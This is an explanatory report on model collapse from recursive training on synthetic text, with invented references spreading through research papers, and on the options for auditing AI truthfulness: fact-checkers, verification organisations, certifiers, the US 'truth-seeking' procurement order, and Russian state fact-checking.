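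In this set-up, each generation's text replaced everything before it, which isn't how developers work. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original text in every generation, the models got only slightly worse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues kept all of it. They trained small models on children's stories and measured each one's error in predicting stories it had not seen. The error grew over the generations when new text replaced old, but stayed level or fell when new text was added to the old.

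For simple linear models, there is also a proof that keeping earlier data limits the error. If the first generation has an error of e and each model's output replaces the previous training data, every generation adds another e, so the error after n generations is n × e. If the output is added to the earlier data instead, the newest text is a smaller share of the dataset each time. Generation i then adds only about e/i², and the total error never exceeds e × π²/6, or about 1.64e. Having more text is not enough by itself, because the error still grows without limit, though slowly, when the dataset grows at the same rate but contains only the latest model's output.

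This is good evidence that keeping old data matters, but the supposedly real stories were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In a parallel test with pictures of faces, however, details such as glasses disappeared even though the original pictures stayed in the training set.

### The dispute since 2024

Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. In one study of images, researchers found that the error doubled and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues said it was not, because the error had stopped rising.

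Schaeffer and colleagues, including two people from the 2024 reply, think AI-written web pages are unlikely to make future models useless. In the simplest mathematical version of the process, the number of generations before total collapse grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, so with a dataset the size of the web, collapse would take trillions of generations. They still expect models to lose rare material, but say nobody knows how much or how quickly.

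Other research is less reassuring. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which collapse still occurs when developers mix real and synthetic text. It also cites an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse unless developers keep adding new real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on the accumulated data still performs worse than one trained on real data alone.

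Work from 2026 is mostly about which conditions keep training stable. In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), 10% real text in each round was enough to keep a small GPT model stable. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from each other, and concludes that a model can train entirely on synthetic text without collapsing if the source of that text is itself stable. These results suggest that the jackrabbit output resulted from an extreme experimental design.

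They are less reassuring for a developer who collects text from the open web. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), the known remedies assume that the developer controls the loop, knows which model wrote the text, or has labels to check it against. Schaeffer and colleagues note that large companies do have copies of the web from before chatbots. Those copies can protect a model's knowledge of older subjects, such as medieval churches, but they contain nothing about recent events, such as this year's elections.

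### Lost variety and false statements

Most of these experiments measure variety or prediction error rather than falsehood. Random sampling can remove rare mistakes as easily as rare truths. Suppose that 95 of 100 documents give the right year for a museum's opening and five give the wrong one. If each generation only copies a random sample of the previous one, eventually only one year remains. Shumailov and colleagues' mathematics implies that the wrong year has a 5% chance of being the one that remains, so the expected share of errors stays at 5%. But the sources no longer disagree, so readers and auditors lose the clue that would have led them to check.

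The false share rises only if the models add errors of their own, which is h in the formula. Some evidence suggests that they do. In *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2026), two small Qwen models trained for four generations on earlier models' answers to medical research questions, and the share of answers that the accompanying text supported fell. In an example from *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a model trained for several rounds on synthetic text changed the institutions in a dietitian's biography and added degrees that look made up.

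Loss of variety can also make a model's output false. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on radiology reports and then trained each later generation only on its predecessor's output. The vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200, and by the fourth generation a sample of reports mentioned no fractures or nodules, which would be wrong for any patient who had one. The rate of false reassurance, in which a model issued a reassuring report despite a serious finding, tripled to 40%. Mixing in real records while filtering for quality preserved much more of the variety.

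Text can lose detail when a model repeatedly rewrites its own output, even if the model isn't retrained. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), an unchanged model rephrased clinical notes five times, each time working from its previous version. Software that used the notes to predict whether patients would return to hospital did as well as before, but software that assigned diagnosis codes, which depend on fine detail, did steadily worse.

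### Invented references in published research

Scientific papers are one of the few places outside the laboratory where researchers can count AI errors as they enter the record. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) tracked references to papers that don't exist. These references were still becoming more common when the data ended in late 2025, even though newer models could search for real papers. Some appeared in a paper's preprint and remained in the published version.

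Once a paper is out, other researchers can copy its invented references, and developers, who use the same open-access collections, can train models on it. The second step is a prediction, because the study did not test whether later models repeat particular invented references. Anyone can check whether a title exists by looking it up, so publishers could remove most of these errors before they spread. According to the study, real references attached to claims that the cited paper doesn't support will probably cause much more trouble, because finding them requires reading the cited paper.

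## Who could do the auditing: interviews, laws and institutional proposals

Checking whether a cited paper supports a claim takes a reader with time, some knowledge of the subject, and either a salary or a reason to volunteer. Most errors AI systems make when they judge claims also take such a reader to find. The table compares six candidates for this work.

| Candidate | What it can see | What it knows | Who pays | Whom it might favour | Can it force a correction? |
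|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | All traffic, every model version, rejected training pages | Its own system, but few subjects in depth | Itself | Itself | Yes, the same day |
| Professional fact-checkers | Public posts and any answers they collect | How to verify claims, local politics and languages | Donors, news organisations, platforms | Their funders | Only if a platform has agreed to act on their ratings |
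| Crowds | Public posts and pages | A great deal, very unevenly | Usually nobody | The most active members | They can edit Wikipedia or add a note on X |
| Governments | Whatever a law or contract lets them demand | Depends on the experts they hire | Taxpayers | The party in power | Yes, through fines, courts or contracts |
| Independent institutes | Whatever the operator or the law allows | How to design tests | Often the operator | Whoever pays | Only if a law or contract backs them |
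| Other AI systems | Any text someone gives them | A great deal, with errors in common | Whoever runs them | Models like themselves | No, someone has to act on their output |

Only the operator has both full access and the power to fix an error immediately, but it also has the most to lose from a published error rate. An AI system can't really be an auditor in its own right, because someone has to choose the model, write its instructions and decide what to do about its verdicts.

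### What 29 fact-checkers want

Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers between May and September 2025 for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026). The fact-checkers' organisations operate in 41 countries and belong to the International Fact-Checking Network, which requires members to pass an independent check of their methods and non-partisanship.

One fact-checker called Community Notes "a good idea that has been badly implemented". The fact-checkers liked that volunteers can cover local and emerging claims, and some of them watch the notes for leads. But they complained that notes on divisive topics appear late or never, that a "loud minority" can decide what counts as helpful, and that outsiders can't see who writes or rates a note. A fact-checker in Southeast Asia rarely saw notes.

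They were open to AI, which they already used for transcription, summaries and finding earlier fact-checks. They thought it could draft notes quickly, but they worried about invented sources, bias and a lack of local context. Many wanted a person to review every AI-written note before publication.

The interviewers asked about AI in Community Notes as something coming "soon", so the answers are mostly predictions. The fact-checkers expected notes to fail on contentious claims, and notes did fail in this way during the Los Angeles vote count in 2026. The fact-checkers also saw promise in having AI merge several people's contributions, which would give readers some context instead of none. X's collaborative notes later tried something similar, but few of them became visible.

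Nearly everyone wanted crowds and professionals to work together. Bozkurt and colleagues combined the fact-checkers' suggestions with their own in a design with three stages:

1. Users flag posts, and an AI system classifies each one and decides who should look at it.
2. Volunteers, with AI help in drafting, add notes to claims that are easy to check, such as an old photo presented as new.
3. Professional fact-checkers investigate claims that are complex, highly contested or potentially harmful. Volunteers can pass difficult claims up to them.

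Bozkurt and colleagues also want platforms to support fact-checkers financially and to give volunteers better incentives, as Wikipedia and Reddit do with reputation systems.

The first stage is the weak point because if the AI system treats a dangerous claim as trivial, no expert sees it, and the mistake won't appear in the experts' records. Sending fact-checkers a random sample of all posts, regardless of how the system classified them, would show how often this happens.

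The fact-checkers have an obvious stake in a design that reserves the hardest claims for professionals, because it preserves their jobs. Meta had announced the end of its US fact-checking programme only months before the interviews. The sample also leans towards people comfortable with AI, since participants had to use generative AI at work. Still, the fact-checkers didn't ask for a monopoly, and one said it was "terrible thinking" to assume that either group had to replace the other.

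### Institutes that need the operator's permission

Several US states have begun to write laws for a newer kind of auditor, the independent verification organisation, a licensed body of experts that tests whether an AI system meets set requirements. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that such evaluators now have little independence, because the leading developers largely control what they test, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their labs with access like an employee's, but tensions over publishing the findings soon followed.

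The laws mostly won't help with false answers. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state designate verification organisations but doesn't require any developer to use one. Connecticut has a pilot scheme for up to five such organisations, and Virginia is studying the idea. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, but these concern catastrophic risks, which don't include an AI answer that attributes someone else's criminal conviction to a doctor.

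Kalkar and colleagues want these bodies to cover everyday harms too. In their design, a finding would apply only to the version and use the evaluator tested, so a developer couldn't advertise a good result for one product as approval of its whole brand. That restriction makes sense for truth-labelling systems, given that Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often through the developer interface than in its public replies on X. They also want to separate who pays from who evaluates. All four authors work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, so they could gain from laws that require more of it.

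### Certifiers and adjudicators

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues made the most detailed proposal for auditing truthfulness in particular in *Truthful AI* (2021). They proposed that society set standards for what AI systems assert, as it does for people through laws against fraud, perjury and defamation. A ban on lying would be hard to apply, because lying normally involves intent and it is unclear what a language model intends. They instead suggested banning "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that the system could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

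Google's mix-up over the doctor in Aachen would probably qualify, since its software could have compared the answer with the sources. A wrong guess about a fire that started an hour ago might qualify too, if the system presented it as fact rather than as unconfirmed.

Evans and colleagues describe two ways to apply the standard. Certifiers would test a system before release, and adjudicators would rule on statements it made afterwards. Each would miss errors that the other could find. A certifier can ask a system thousands of questions but would be unlikely to ask about one doctor in Aachen. An adjudicator could have considered his complaint, but would hear only about errors that somebody noticed.

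AI evaluators could do some of the auditing. Evans and colleagues point out that using a panel of them helps only if its members make independent errors. Later measurements suggest that their errors are not independent.

The proposal itself warns that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship and propaganda. With several bodies, no single one would decide, but anyone trying to capture one would have more targets.

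Whether five certifiers are safer than one depends on how many must approve a system. Suppose, for illustration, that each certifier has an independent 10% chance of being captured. If a system needs approval from a majority of the five, at least three must be captured to control the outcome, and the chance of that is 0.9%, much lower than the 10% risk with a single certifier. If a developer can choose its certifier, as large platforms choose their auditors under EU law, one captured certifier is enough, and the chance that at least one of the five is captured is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

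Evans and colleagues also consider decentralised evaluation, modelled on Wikipedia, open-source software or prediction markets. These systems might be harder to capture because they rely on many scattered people who are hard to identify. A commenter discussing the paper on the Alignment Forum found this too optimistic. The objection seems reasonable, since a handful of users made a large share of the human suggestions on Grokipedia.

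### What a certificate measures

Another post on the same forum, *Truthfulness, standards and credibility*, argues that even a certifier free from capture can't observe truth directly. It can only judge whether a statement seems true according to its own process, so developers will optimise for what it finds credible. The post suggests that the label "Credible AI" might lead to less misplaced trust than "Truthful AI".

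X already has a mild version of this problem because it trained its AI note writer on what raters had found helpful. A certifier could reduce the problem by asking questions the developer hasn't seen and checking a fresh random sample of the answers against primary sources, but the certifier's blind spots would remain.

A certificate could also make the remaining errors more harmful. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that stricter accuracy requirements may lead people to trust misinformation more, since accuracy in law often means agreement with a chosen dataset. A reader in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Truthful AI* imagined rival "Ministries of Truth", in which people trusted an AI system because the right ministry had certified it. The experiments in which readers followed a chatbot's wrong verdicts make this risk plausible, although none tested a certificate.

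Some of this authority already exists outside government. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), widely used tests become standards in practice because developers compete on them, and so they help determine "which truths they are calibrated towards". In one small example, SimpleQA Verified, Google researchers revised the answer key of a test that other people use to judge Google's models. They explained their method, which makes their decisions easier to check, but nobody appointed them to decide the right answers.

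Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, would object to that last part even if every answer were correct, because people also ask who had the right to make the rules, and good performance doesn't settle that. Abiri wants institutions the public already recognises to set the important rules, with reasons ordinary people can follow and impartial review of disputed decisions. Meta's Oversight Board provides reasoned review, but Abiri argues that a body created by a company can't explain why the company should have such power over public speech.

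Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean that people believe power is exercised rightfully. An auditor that the public accepts can therefore be legitimate and still be wrong. Public acceptance gives people a reason to comply with a ruling, but they would still need the evidence to know whether it was correct.

### The case for having no official auditor

Any authority on truth will sometimes make mistakes. If every AI system has to agree with it, all of them will repeat each mistake, and no system will give a different answer that could reveal it. The authority's power also passes to whoever runs it next, who may be someone its founders would never have trusted. Competing systems and open data avoid these problems. A company's error stays in its own product, a rival can profit by pointing it out, and anyone can examine the evidence without asking an official.

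R Street's *Fact Checking in the Age of AI* makes a version of this case for the United States. It treats AI output as constitutionally protected speech and argues that, apart from narrow exceptions such as defamation, the government should no more regulate its truthfulness than that of a newspaper's editorial page. It also argues that users who notice a slant will share screenshots and switch to a competitor.

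This is a good argument against letting an official decide what AI systems must call true, but it is less convincing as a plan for finding errors. Comparing products reveals an error only when they disagree, and models often share mistakes. An official auditor that relied on AI judges would have the same weakness, so shared errors are mainly a reason for any auditor to check claims against primary sources.

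Users also notice some errors much more easily than others. They may well recognise a political slant because they can compare it with their own opinions, but few would notice a wrong opening date for the Bob Marley museum. Evans and colleagues expected market forces to supply too little truthfulness, and one likely reason is that customers can't reward accuracy they can't observe.

Market concentration is a further problem. AI Overviews reach billions of people, many of whom only wanted to search. Someone on X who distrusts Grok can open another chatbot, but the notes under posts still come mostly from X's AI writers. People can't choose between training filters they have never heard of. Switching products may not change the source either, since several chatbots cite Grokipedia.

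Open data has a better record. Grokipedia's public edit logs allowed outsiders to discover that it had stopped reviewing edits, and most of what is known about AI-written notes comes from data that X publishes. But the operators can withdraw that access, and R Street opposes laws that would force companies to reveal how their models work, comparing such laws to making Coca-Cola publish its recipe.

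That comparison is compatible with an audit. An auditor can test a random sample of an AI system's answers without seeing its code, just as a food inspector can test a bottle from the shop without knowing the recipe. A law could require large operators to supply such a sample, with private details removed, to several competing auditors. The auditors would publish their evidence but couldn't order an operator to change an answer. R Street would probably dislike the compulsion, but the law wouldn't create a single authority over truth.

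### The US order on "truth-seeking" AI

The US government has taken a different route, using its power as a customer. President Trump signed the order published as the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) on 23 July 2025. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
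- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", which stands for diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The first principle is hard to fault as a standard. Under it, answering "unconfirmed" in the first hours of a news story would even count in a model's favor. One of the order's examples is also a plain factual error, in which a model changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures.

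The two principles are hard to apply together. The order objects to incorporating concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" into AI, but researchers have evidence-based disagreements about both. A model that accurately summarised a study of racial discrimination could satisfy the first principle and still look suspect under the second. The official guidance on the order omits the words "such as DEI" when quoting the second principle, which makes it read more neutrally, but the order still includes them.

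### How agencies check compliance

That guidance, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), relies mainly on paperwork. Before buying a model, an agency must ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its training, instructions for users, and a way to report bad outputs, for which a general email inbox is enough.

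An agency that wants more information can ask what the developer did in training that affects factual accuracy, what standing instructions the model follows, and how the model scored in the vendor's own tests for bias and accuracy. After the purchase, staff can report answers that break the principles. If the vendor refuses to correct a problem, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor then pays for removing the system.

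The threat of losing a federal contract gives agencies more power over an operator than most outside auditors have. But the guidance doesn't require agencies to test a random sample of answers, and it sets no error rate at which a model fails. A vendor could correct every answer staff reported without anyone learning how many others were wrong. The order also gives the public no enforceable rights, so someone misinformed by a government chatbot can't sue under it.

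Federal agencies were still adopting the rules in autumn 2026. They had until 11 March to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued its instructions in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause. According to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), the draft would have required vendors to submit to government testing, which would fill the largest gap in the guidance.

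The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, called the draft unworkable because language models give probabilistic answers and can't be perfectly accurate. It asked that vendors instead be required to make "commercially reasonable efforts." The alliance is right that models can't be perfectly accurate, but a contract could set a tolerable error rate and a way to measure it. Under the alliance's proposal, a vendor could comply without anyone measuring the errors.

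Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still had objections to the revised GSA clause on AI, including to its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA incorporated some of the comments and issued the clause around the start of October. Agencies can use it immediately, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Reactions were mixed, and even some relieved commenters worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The Pentagon sent its purchasing officials a memo on the two principles, Harper (2026) reported on 23 October in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The Office of Management and Budget's guidance exempts national security systems but encourages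 agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

The concern about slant has some basis. 商傳媒 cites a Washington Post analysis of about 29 sensitive topics in which GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43% of the time, both sides 47%, and never only the right-leaning view. But slant and falsehood need separate tests, because whether an answer is balanced doesn't determine whether it is accurate.

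The government is also not a neutral customer. In a dispute over the military's use of Anthropic's models, Trump called the company "woke" and for a time ordered agencies to stop using them. A vendor in that position has reason to wonder whether an official who finds its answers biased is objecting to the answers or to the company.

### States with their own fact-checkers

Some governments produce the verdicts themselves. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) describes Russian projects that borrow the methods and vocabulary of fact-checking. "War on Fakes" endorses claims that suit the official account of the war in Ukraine and dismisses others as manipulation. During the pandemic, Coronafake invited the public to collect news reports that contradicted official figures, including the number of deaths. Russia also sponsors a Global Fact-Checking Network, whose name closely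 resembles that of the independent International Fact-Checking Network.

These projects have several features that people recommend for auditors, such as public participation and organisational separation from AI companies, but they are not free to find the government wrong. A useful test of any official auditor is therefore whether it has ever ruled against its funder.

National AI models could have the same limits built into their answers. Asmolov cites journalists' experiments in which the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT censored questions about the war in Ukraine and about Chinese politics, while Chinese models restricted discussion of Russian politics. Someone who used a Chinese model to check a Russian one might therefore get matching answers for political reasons, which is another way for errors to correlate. Russia is also drafting a ban on Western models such as ChatGPT, Gemini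 and Claude, which would make comparison even harder.

Asmolov calls the evidence partial. The head of the Russian news agency TASS has said that the Global Fact-Checking Network uses AI to identify false information, but Asmolov treats this as a statement of intent, not proof that the system works. He also worries about democracies, because national models built on different assumptions could leave countries without a shared set of facts.

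Asmolov proposes that AI systems present competing interpretations. He denies that this makes all claims equally valid, and he thinks authoritarian governments would find the approach harder to exploit. That is less certain than he suggests, since a government that controls a model can also choose which interpretations the model presents.

One of his examples shows why checking individual verdicts isn't enough either. Fact-checkers linked to the Iranian government pointed out that AI had altered some images of protests, and used this as evidence that the protests were staged. An auditor who checked only whether the images were altered would have marked the fact-check correct.
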